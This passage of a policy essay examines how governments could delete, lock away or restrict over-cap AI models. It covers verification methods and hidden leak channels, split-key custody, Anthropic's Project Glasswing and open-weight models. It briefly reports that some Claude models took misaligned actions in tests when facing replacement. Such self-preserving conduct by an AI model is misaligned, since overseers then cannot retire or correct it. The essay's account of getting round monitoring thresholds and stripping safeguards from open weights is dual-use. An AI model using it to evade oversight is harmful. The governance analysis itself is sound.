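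The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the scheme, gives the rule that if n random checks all succeed, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that less than 3/n of the traffic is false. So 300 clean checks limit cheating to 1 per cent, and 10,000 limit it to 0.03 per cent. For a service that answers a billion requests a day, 0.03 per cent is still 300,000 answers. Repeating the checks every day would lower the limit or catch the cheater.

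Recomputation is useful only if an honest data centre gives the same answer twice. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and AI chips split up sums in different ways. Accepting approximate matches leaves a gap, which was about 1 per cent of the output in the prototypes considered in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the gap can mostly be closed. The results matched to the last bit when the inspector knew the weights, the chip type, the software versions, how the work was divided and how many requests the chips processed together. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

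Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact results of several Nvidia chips, so inspectors would not need identical hardware. The largest complete test used a model with 4 billion parameters, 1/250 the size of a trillion-parameter model. Scaling the program up to larger models is mostly an engineering task, but any software update could break the exact match, so inspectors would have to retest the whole system regularly.

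Recording all the traffic is further from practical use. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a recording device that uses glass fibre splitters to give both sides the same signal, so neither has to trust the other's chips. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. The device is meant to keep a forbidden model's results from leaving the data centre unnoticed, but it would not stop the owner from running the model inside.

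Stopping every leak is unrealistic, but Cankaya thinks engineers could keep hidden channels below a few kilobits per second. At 1 kilobit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak, while 10 megabytes of text could leave every day. A limit like this could keep a model from spreading further, but it is less reliable against an owner who uses the model for research and needs to get only a few pages of conclusions out.

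Monitoring also covers only the data centres that inspectors know about, and a hidden copy needs very few chips. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would fit on 13 H100s, below the MIRI draft's 16-chip threshold for monitoring. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden weapons had a median error of 15 per cent. If agencies made the same error with chips, they could miss 150,000 in a country that had a million.

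### Records and people

People are the only practical source of evidence about undeclared copies. Inspectors can ask for training logs, which show when the developer saved checkpoints, and for backup records, cloud storage bills and lists of staff with access. They can then ask what happened to each copy. Cankaya suggests that an agreement should require developers to register a hash of every checkpoint during training. This would give inspectors a nearly complete list for future models, but it comes too late for most existing ones.

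Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider them likely to be effective and note that they have strong precedents. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are less sure, because success depends on how many people are in on the secret and how loyal they are. If each of k insiders has an independent chance a of reporting a hidden copy, the chance that at least one does is:

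1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

If 20 insiders each have an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. With three insiders, it is only 14 per cent. Whistleblowers are therefore much better protection against secret retraining, which would need many engineers, than against a hidden copy of the weights, which one administrator can make. Rewards and legal protection would make each insider more likely to report, as would personal liability for false statements, which the Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders already rely on.

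The methods differ in how soon a government could use them.

| Method | What a clean result would show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of erasure | The tested memory held only the inspector's data at that moment | Tests on microcontrollers and an AI server, none on a whole data centre |
| Key destruction | Copies encrypted with that key are unreadable | Hardware on sale, but perhaps too weak against states |
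| Recomputing answers | The sampled answers came from an approved model | Laboratory tests on small and mid-sized models |
| Recording all traffic | Recorded results all have a declared source | Design only |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Nobody questioned knew of, or admitted to, a hidden copy | Usable now, reliability unknown |

Baker and colleagues expect owners to be able to get around the technical methods until research advances substantially. Their report covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A stored copy of the weights uses no chips, so even the most ambitious version of their scheme would not cover it.

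### Retraining a deleted model

A developer that keeps the training data and code can train the model again, even after a perfectly verified deletion. The second run would produce different weights, because training involves random choices, but the new model would probably have much the same abilities. It would need less experimentation than the original, since the developer would already know which settings to use.

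A saved checkpoint would make this faster still. If a developer had trained a model with 10²⁶ operations and kept a checkpoint from 90 per cent of the way through, it could finish training from there with 10²⁵. On 100,000 H100 chips, that takes about three days, instead of 29 for the full run. A deletion order therefore has to cover checkpoints as well as the finished model.

Retraining also takes less compute as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls 3-fold to 60-fold each year, a wider range than the one used for the earlier catch-up times. At the fastest rate, a developer could legally match the 10²⁶ model under a cap of 10²⁴ after 13 months.

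Until then, retraining is easier to detect than a hidden copy, because it is much more like the large-scale activity that the verification reports were written to help detect. Where inspectors already monitor the large data centres, a developer that had deleted its model and kept no copy would have trouble rebuilding it in secret. Without that monitoring, deletion might delay a determined developer by only a month or two.

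A government could try to lengthen the delay by also ordering the developer to delete its data and code. The developer could collect text from the public web again, but the tasks and graded answers it made for reinforcement learning would be expensive to replace. However, the developer would need much of the same material to train the smaller models that the cap allows, so an order to delete all of it would also restrict lawful work.

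## Could the models be locked away or restricted instead of deleted?

Deletion is hard to verify and impossible to undo, so a government might prefer to keep the weights and control their use. It could let owners run a model only in monitored facilities, allow access only to approved users, or encrypt the weights and divide the key among several parties. It could also combine these measures, for instance by letting approved hospitals send requests to a model in a guarded data centre.

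### A guarded data centre

In a monitored facility, the owner would keep its chips and staff but share control of the building. Cankaya's design for an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China illustrates how this could work. Guards and cameras would record everyone who entered or left, and which machines they touched. Sensors would detect radio or sound signals that might carry data out, and would send inspectors only an alarm. Inspectors would check the cabling and a random sample of the equipment. Only models on an agreed list could run, even for the company's internal work, and sampled traffic would show whether the owner complied. The agreement could also forbid some uses of a listed model, such as fraud.

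Some alarms would be false, because a mismatch in the records might come from a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, as well as from cheating. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate, with the owner disclosing more at each step until they find the cause. Otherwise a cheater could blame faulty equipment every time, or a bug could wreck the agreement. Cankaya also expects owners to accept the system only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

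### Splitting the key

An owner can encrypt the weights and divide the key so that any three of five holders can restore it but two cannot. The usual method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the key is the number 7. A computer picks a random curve that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as:

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

Each holder receives the value at one other point.

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
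|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 12 | 21 | 34 | 51 | 72 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Any other three holders use different multipliers and get the same answer. Holders 1 and 2 can't recover the key alone, because they don't know the third share. If it were 37 instead of 34, the key would be 10. Real systems use far larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares give no information about the key.

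In an American–Chinese agreement, the five holders might be the two governments, an international agency and two neutral countries, perhaps Switzerland and Singapore. But the agency and the neutral countries could then unlock a model against the wishes of both powers. If each power wanted a veto, they could take two shares each, give the agency one and require four to unlock a model. Neither power could then unlock it without the other, and losing one share would not prevent unlocking. But either power could also block an urgent use that everyone else supported.

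Splitting a key protects against both theft and loss. If a thief had an independent 5 per cent chance of obtaining each share, the chance of getting at least three of the five would be about 0.12 per cent. If each holder had the same independent chance of accidentally losing its share, the chance of losing at least three would also be about 0.12 per cent. Real risks are not independent, however, because a spy agency that can break into one government's vault may well be able to break into another's, and allies may pool their shares.

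The safeguard is weakest when somebody wants to run the model. If three holders combined their shares on an ordinary computer, its operator could copy the whole key or the decrypted weights. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes hardware that could prevent this. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that controlled everything going in and out. An agreement could require developers to encrypt weights so that they ran only on such chips. If someone tried to open the case, the chip would erase its secrets and permanently disable itself by blowing microscopic fuses.

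A set number of parties would have to sign any change to the chips' rules, and the chips could stop working unless they received a signed update every three months or so. The holders would then have to approve each renewal, and if they could not agree, the model would stop at the next deadline. But Petrie and colleagues also suggest letting owners return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, to prevent regulators from imposing ever stricter ones. Those basic rules would have to keep over-cap weights locked, or any owner could unlock the weights by switching to them. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues expected the chips to take several years to develop and were unsure how secure they would be.

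### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has already restricted a model to approved users. In April 2026 it offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Participants reached the model through Anthropic or a cloud provider, so they didn't need a copy of the weights.

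In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many ran power, water, health or communications services, and each had to meet security requirements first. In October it moved the participants into a wider scheme with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

- Applicants prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they have the required protections.
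- Anthropic normally keeps records of their use so that it can look for abuse.
- They may work on their own systems, but need separate approval to serve customers.
- Anthropic reviews applicants for the highest level together with the US government, and it can narrow or withdraw any grant.

After a month, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla alone had fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched only 75 of them by then.

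The gap between finding and fixing then widened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records by 2 November, but only 217 marked as fixed. Poireault (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and rejected 19. These figures cover only part of the project. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can see only the open-source part, not what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products.

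VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But a successful restriction would produce the same result, since defenders would find the flaws first. Glasswing shows that approved users can benefit from a restricted model. It also suggests that a shortage of people to check and repair software limits the benefit more than limited access does.

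Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but members of a private online forum got in on the day it was announced, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). One worked for an outside contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's habits, Fortune (2026) reported. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, and the breach apparently caused no serious harm. With 200 approved organisations, even a 1 per cent chance of a breach at each would make at least one breach about 87 per cent likely. However, an owner can cancel a stolen login but cannot recall stolen weights.

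The US government kept its own list of approved users for a few days in June. After suspending access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it allowed access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions named in an annex to a letter, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Officials in Europe and other allied countries were frustrated that their access depended on Washington. Any list that one country controls will have this problem, so an international agreement would need a shared procedure for admitting users.

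A government could also apply different rules to different products built on the same model. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public gets Fable, which has safeguards that limit its help with hacking and biology, and vetted organisations get Mythos. A law that classified models only by their weights would have to treat the two products alike.

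### The last stocks of smallpox

The longest-running precedent for custody is the smallpox virus, which killed up to 30 per cent of the people who caught it. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and since 1984 only two laboratories have had permission to keep the live virus. One belongs to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the other is VECTOR, a state research centre in Siberia. Under the rules described in WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), international inspectors visit both every two years, researchers need WHO's permission to work with live virus, and no other laboratory may hold more than 20 per cent of the virus's genome.

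The smallpox virus stocks were supposed to be kept only temporarily. WHO experts first recommended destroying them in 1986, and governments later set a deadline of the end of 1993. They moved it to June 1999 and then to 2002, when they allowed the laboratories to keep the virus for research. In 2011, after Iran led opposition to an American and Russian plan, they postponed the decision for another three years, MyJoyOnline reported. The stocks still exist, and when WHO inspected the Atlanta laboratory in spring 2026, it found nothing that needed immediate correction.

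Supporters of destroying the smallpox virus argue that it could escape and that research no longer justifies the risk. In 1978 a photographer at a medical school in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox at work and died. By 2018 most of WHO's advisers on the virus saw no need to keep it for vaccine development beyond studies already approved. But most thought researchers still needed it to develop antiviral drugs, the first of which had won American approval that July.

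Opponents of destruction add that it would not reliably eliminate smallpox. In 2014 staff at an American government facility found 16 forgotten vials, six of which contained live virus. By 2016 scientists had also built a related virus, horsepox, from scratch, so a skilled laboratory might be able to recreate smallpox. Deleting over-cap models raises the same two problems, because an old backup may survive and a developer can train a similar model again.

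The two smallpox laboratories show that rival powers can accept outside inspection of something dangerous for decades. But a model's owner could earn billions by getting it back, whereas nobody makes money by releasing smallpox. The repeated postponements of the virus's destruction also suggest that custody tends to become permanent if destruction needs a new agreement. An AI law could make destruction the default by requiring the holders to destroy their shares of the key on a fixed date unless they voted to keep them.

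### Reasons to keep the weights

Researchers can learn things from a stored model that its old outputs would not show. If a model had deceived its users, researchers could examine its weights for the cause or use it to test a new method for detecting deception. Inspectors could also use the stored model to identify an illegal copy. Only a few approved people would need access for this work, so the model would not have to be available to the public.

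A government might also want to release the model later. If it had ordered Anthropic to delete Mythos Preview in April 2026 and imposed a cap, the company could not have trained a replacement of the same size once its safeguards improved in June. Custody makes the most sense if better safeguards or tests are likely to arrive before newer models make the old one obsolete.

According to the text quoted by haggstrom in *On model weight preservation*, Anthropic promised on 4 November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had released, and of those it would put to significant internal use in future, for at least as long as the company exists. Safety was one reason for the promise. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that some Claude models took misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. If models behave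 this way outside tests, an order to delete them might make them more dangerous in their last weeks, and a promise to store them instead might reduce that risk.

Another reason was the models' welfare. Anthropic thinks Claude models show signs of "human-like cognitive and psychological sophistication", and its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists possible harm to their welfare among the downsides of retiring them. The company interviews models about their retirement, and in January 2026 Opus 3 became the first to go through the full process. Nobody knows whether a model has interests that retirement could harm. Keeping the weights lets people reconsider if they later conclude that it does, but a government would have to weigh that possibility against the risk that the weights are stolen.

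Anthropic keeps sole control of the files, so its promise doesn't amount to custody. A deletion order would force the company to break that promise, but a custody order could be written to let the company keep it.

### How custody can fail

A custodian's store would be an obvious target for thieves, whereas a real deletion would leave nothing in the official store to steal. Encryption helps greatly while a model is idle, since a thief would need both the file and enough shares of the key. It helps less when the model is in daily use, because the chips that run it must be able to decrypt it.

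The state where the weights are stored could also seize them. Its soldiers could expel the inspectors from a monitored data centre in an afternoon. If the key is split, the state would still need the shares held abroad or a way to break the hardware, so no government should hold enough shares, alone or with its close allies, to unlock the model. A host state can also cut off everyone else's access, as the United States did with its June order, which Anthropic obeyed the same day.

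If an agreement collapses, a stored model can return to use very quickly. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and that Anthropic promised to restore it worldwide the next day. If a country keeps large data centres and could soon retrain the model, deletion adds little more than a month or two to the breakout time. If the country has only 1,000 chips, retraining a 10²⁶ model would take years, so deletion has a very large advantage over custody.

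A split key would partly guard against a quick return. Under the arrangement in which each power holds two shares and four are needed to decrypt the file, either power could make the file useless by destroying its own shares as soon as the other announced that it was leaving. This would effectively delete the models, provided that nobody had copied the shares or extracted the key from a chip.

| Failure | Custody | Deletion |
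|---|---|---|
| Theft from the official store | Possible, but harder with a split key | Nothing to steal |
| Secret copy made before the handover | No protection | No protection |
| Seizure by the host state | Possible if it gets enough shares or breaks the hardware | Nothing to seize, though the state could order retraining |
| End of the agreement | Model may return within days | Return depends on chips, data and code |

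Neither method protects against a secret copy made earlier. Custody may give owners slightly less reason to cheat, because they can hope to get the model back or earn money from approved uses. But an owner that expects the agreement to fail would still want its own copy.

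## What can be done about open-weight models already released?

Custody and deletion both depend on knowing who holds the weights, and nobody knows that once a developer has published them. A government can still make a released model harder to obtain, sell, improve and run on a large scale, but none of these measures reaches everyone.

### How many there are and how good they are

A cap of 10²⁴ operations would cover nearly every leading open-weight model, while a cap of 10²⁵ would cover very few. The figures below are Epoch AI's estimates, except Kimi K3's.

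| Open-weight model | Training compute (FLOP) | Caps it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | Unpublished, probably about 10²⁵ | 10²⁴, perhaps 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴, 10²⁵ |

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its documentation, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, but not the number of training tokens. By the usual formula for training compute, K3 would reach 10²⁵ operations with about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the earlier K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and post-training adds compute, so K3 is probably close to a 10²⁵ cap or slightly above it. Reaching 10²⁶ would take about 160 trillion tokens, which is implausible. None of the open-weight models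 with compute estimates in Epoch AI's comparison reaches 10²⁶ either.

An open model trained below a cap can match a closed one trained far above it. On Epoch AI's capability index, Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and Grok 4 scores 147, a difference well within the margin of error, although Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute to train. A rollback under a cap of 10²⁶ would remove Grok 4, but anyone could still download Kimi K2.5.

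The best open models trail the best released closed ones by four to ten months. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general index between January and May 2026, and its *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, but only four to six on public ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because public questions can end up in a model's training data.

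Even with this delay, open models have become useful to attackers. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites an American developer's finding that the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. The report also cites public accounts of an attacker breaking into several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 with a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. That tool would have remained available even if closed models had been withdrawn.

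Nobody knows how many copies of these models exist. Meta announced in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models a billion times. That total includes small models and repeated downloads by the same users, but leaves out copies that users passed to each other.

### Why nobody can undo a release

The basic problem is that developers cannot recall released models and users can bypass the models' safeguards (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, so someone with a fast home connection of 1 gigabit per second can download them in a little over three hours. File-sharing networks let users fetch pieces of a file from each other, so no central site needs to hold it.

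Searching for the original file would also miss many modified copies. A company can fine-tune a model, compress it, rename it and build it into a product, and its hash will no longer match the original's. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies already use Chinese open models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track.

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) contrasts model weights with telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The US Congress paid rural phone companies to remove that equipment. The approved costs reached $4.98 billion, and the work was unfinished after six years, even though officials were looking for physical machines.

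### Download sites and hosting companies

Many people download weights from Hugging Face, an American platform, or ModelScope, run by the Chinese company Alibaba. If the US government ordered Hugging Face to remove K3, American students and small firms that had not yet downloaded it would lose their easiest source. People who already had it could keep using it, and others could get it from ModelScope or file-sharing networks. Removal would therefore work best if the American and Chinese governments ordered it together, and even then it would mainly stop people who would not go to much trouble to get the model.

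Sharma doubts that an American ban on downloads would be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted applies to the government's own purchasing. One law, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found the same approach in October.

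A ban on commercial hosting would affect more people. Few users own a server that can run a large model, so most pay a hosting company for each token. Willison (2026) noted in July that seven companies were already selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter. Such companies advertise, so a regulator can find them. Moonshot already relies on being able to find hosts. Its licence requires any business that hosts models for customers to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if the business's group earns more than $20 million in a year.

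A hosting ban would stop most hobbyists and small businesses, along with criminals who depend on commercial services, but not someone who rented bare chips and loaded the weights onto them. At $2 per chip-hour, a server with eight H100s costs $16 an hour, which a company or a criminal gang could afford. To prevent this, cloud companies would have to check their customers' identities and what they run. Hosts in countries outside the agreement could also keep serving foreign customers.

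The Trump administration has reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. More than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter against broad restrictions. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reported that a trade group for start-ups called a ban on open models "an existential threat to hundreds of companies". A hosting ban based on a cap of 10²⁴ would hurt these companies more than a ban aimed at Chinese models, because it would also cover Llama 3.1-405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

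### Limits on further training

Further training can improve a model after its release. On *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial exams, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than K3. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by post-training K3, and the two models have the same number of parameters. A limit on large post-training runs would stop companies with monitored data centres from improving models this way, whether they had trained the original model or downloaded it.

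Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than developing a stronger version. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the price at a few thousand dollars for Zhipu's model. At $2 per chip-hour, $3,000 buys 1,500 hours on an H100, or about 2 × 10²¹ operations at 40 per cent of peak speed. This is about a fiftieth of the 10²³ operations that the MIRI draft allows for one post-training run, and a fifth of the level at which a run needs approval. The limit would therefore slow the development of stronger versions but do almost nothing to prevent misuse of the published one.

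### Making possession a crime

Since 2015, New South Wales, Australia, has punished possession of digital blueprints for printable guns with up to 14 years in prison. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban possession of AI models with certain abilities. An earlier bill by Senator Josh Hawley could have made knowingly using Chinese models punishable by up to 20 years in prison, according to CoinGeek, and by fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies, according to BitDegree. That bill would have applied to models based on their origin, regardless of size.

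Large companies, universities and hospitals would probably delete their copies if ordered to, because they have lawyers, auditors and employees who might report them. Criminals and foreign governments would keep theirs. If 100,000 people held a model and 99.9 per cent obeyed, 100 copies would remain, and each owner could make more. Police could find these copies only by searching private computers, and even then, encryption could hide them.

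The law would also make criminals of people who downloaded a model when it was legal and forgot about it. Giving people time to delete their copies without penalty would help, as would limiting the offence to those who knowingly keep or share the weights. But requiring proof of knowledge would make the offence harder to prosecute. Possession laws are probably most useful for adding a charge against someone already under investigation for misuse.

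### What it takes to run one

A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes up:

10¹² × 4 / 8 = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes, or 500 gigabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so seven can hold the model's weights. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and a server with eight H100s leaves 140 gigabytes for this. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring begins above 16 chips, twice as many as this server has. At 2025 prices, the server's chips would cost about $250,000.

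One existing model of this kind, Kimi K2 Thinking, has about a trillion parameters and stores most of them at 4 bits. InfoQ (2025) reported that Moonshot trained it to work at this precision, so the compression reduces quality only slightly. The remaining parameters use more bits, which brings the file to nearly 600 gigabytes. This leaves less working memory, but one server can still run the model.

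K3 is nearly three times as large.

| Model at 4 bits per parameter | Size | H100s needed for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 203 GB | 3 |
| A trillion-parameter model | 500 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | 18 |

Running K3 on H100s would take enough chips to exceed the monitoring limit. But newer chips have more memory relative to their speed. Six of Nvidia's B300s can hold K3, and they count as about 14 H100s based on their 16-bit speed. If the agreement also included their extra speed at 4 bits, they would count as more than 16, which is over the limit. The definition of an "H100-equivalent" could therefore determine whether inspectors see the strongest open models.

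A patient user can run K3 without AI chips. The model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, so a server has to read about 52 gigabytes of data per token at 4 bits per parameter. A server with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory that can read 500 gigabytes a second could therefore produce at most about ten tokens a second, or some 800,000 a day. That is too slow for a business with thousands of customers but fast enough for one person working on one project.

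Chip controls would therefore limit large-scale use of a released model, just as they would for a hidden one, but would not stop someone from running a single copy. Lowering the limit from 16 chips to six would cover trillion-parameter models running on H100s, but it would also subject many more laboratories and small firms to inspection. Smaller models are also catching up. In *JFinBench*, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat three different trillion-parameter models despite having about half as many parameters. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

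### Earlier attempts to suppress files

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta sent copyright notices to sites that hosted copies or download tools, but developers were soon running the smaller versions on laptops and training new models from them. Meta's legal position was uncertain, because weights may not qualify for copyright. Meta released the next version openly that July. The largest leaked model took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations to train, by the usual formula, so even a cap of 10²⁴ would not have covered it.

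The US government had similar trouble with encryption. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and it quickly spread abroad. US export law treated strong encryption as a weapon at the time. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Supporters printed PGP's source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

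These export rules led to the first important rulings on code as speech. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was protected speech and that the government could not require a licence to publish it. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

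Film studios had more success in court against DeCSS, a short program from 1999 that unlocked DVDs. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting the program or knowingly linking to it. The court reasoned that the law restricted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. The order didn't remove DeCSS from the internet, and protesters printed the code on T-shirts. In a separate trade secret case, a California court lifted a similar order in 2004 because the program had spread so widely that there was probably no secret left to protect.

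Efforts to remove printable gun files had a less clear result. In May 2013 the group Defense Distributed published the design of a plastic pistol. Within days the State Department demanded that the group remove it, but people had already downloaded it more than 100,000 times, and copies stayed available elsewhere. In 2016 an appeals court refused to let the group republish the files while its lawsuit continued. The court relied on the public interest in national security and did not decide whether the files were protected speech.

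Model weights are probably easier to regulate than source code under these rulings, because people don't read weights to learn what their author thinks. There is also a good argument under *Corley* for a ban on hosting, which would restrict running a model. A licence requirement for publishing weights is closer to the rule that failed in *Bernstein*, and a developer could argue that researchers study weights to learn from them. No American appeals court appears to have settled the question for AI models.

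Anyone with a home computer could use PGP or DeCSS, whereas a large model runs well only on expensive equipment, which makes its use easier for governments to restrict. Trying to suppress the weights would probably fail again, but a government could still keep most businesses from using them.

### Who gains if public weights stay in use?

If a government removes closed models but cannot remove open ones, the strongest available AI falls only to the level of the best open model. Given the gaps above, that sets the frontier back by four to ten months. Removing a closed model that an open one already matches has almost no benefit. It could even do harm if customers moved from a service whose owner blocks dangerous requests and keeps records to a model that anyone can run privately with its safeguards removed.

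A rollback would also reward companies for having released their model weights. Anthropic could lose its main products, while Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba would still have their open models in use around the world and might gain the customers that American companies lost. The Chinese government has encouraged open releases, and President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a 2026 AI conference, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported. American negotiators would therefore have trouble defending an agreement that removed only closed models.

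A company that expected to lose a closed model could publish the weights first. It would give up exclusive control, but nobody could then take the model out of use completely. Any law that treats open-weight models more leniently than closed ones should therefore ban new releases of over-cap weights from the day it is announced. In the United States, that ban would face the legal problem in *Bernstein*.

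Applying the same commercial rules to open and closed models would remove part of the unfairness. If American companies could not sell access to a closed over-cap model, they could not host an open one either. Sharma supports inspecting both open and closed models. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before any model is released. None of this affects private use, but it would prevent a law-abiding company from gaining an advantage just by downloading someone else's model.

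A government could also exempt closed models that are no more capable than the best open one. This would avoid pointless withdrawals, such as removing Grok 4 while Kimi K2.5 stayed available. The comparison would have to use test results, because training compute would rank these two models in the wrong order. It should assess hacking separately, because open models are further behind at hacking.

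### Acting before stronger open models appear

Supporters of a rollback can argue that even a gap of a few months is worth keeping, particularly in hacking. Closed models also help open ones improve. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, partly through fake accounts. The committee has political reasons to emphasise this, but according to Zhou, Anthropic has also reported large-scale attempts to distil its models. If these accounts are right, withdrawing closed models would slow future open ones but not affect those already released.

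The benefit of removing a closed model shrinks as open models catch up. Suppose the closed model is six months ahead of the best open model, and open developers keep improving at the same rate. Removing it today would set the frontier back six months, if no stronger open model were released afterwards. Removing it three months from now would set the frontier back only three months, and removing it after six months would not set it back at all. A government that wants to keep the option of a rollback therefore has to stop stronger open releases early, even if it needs more time to decide about closed models.

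The United States could not limit new open-weight releases alone. Just Security argues that ending American open releases would probably not slow China and would shift the rest of the world towards Chinese models. But Beijing has reportedly considered export controls on its own companies' most advanced weights, so both governments may want to limit new releases. Sharma also argues that countries come to depend more on a model's next version than on the one they have. If China and the United States both stopped publishing stronger weights, the existing ones would stay in circulation, but users would have to maintain and improve them themselves.
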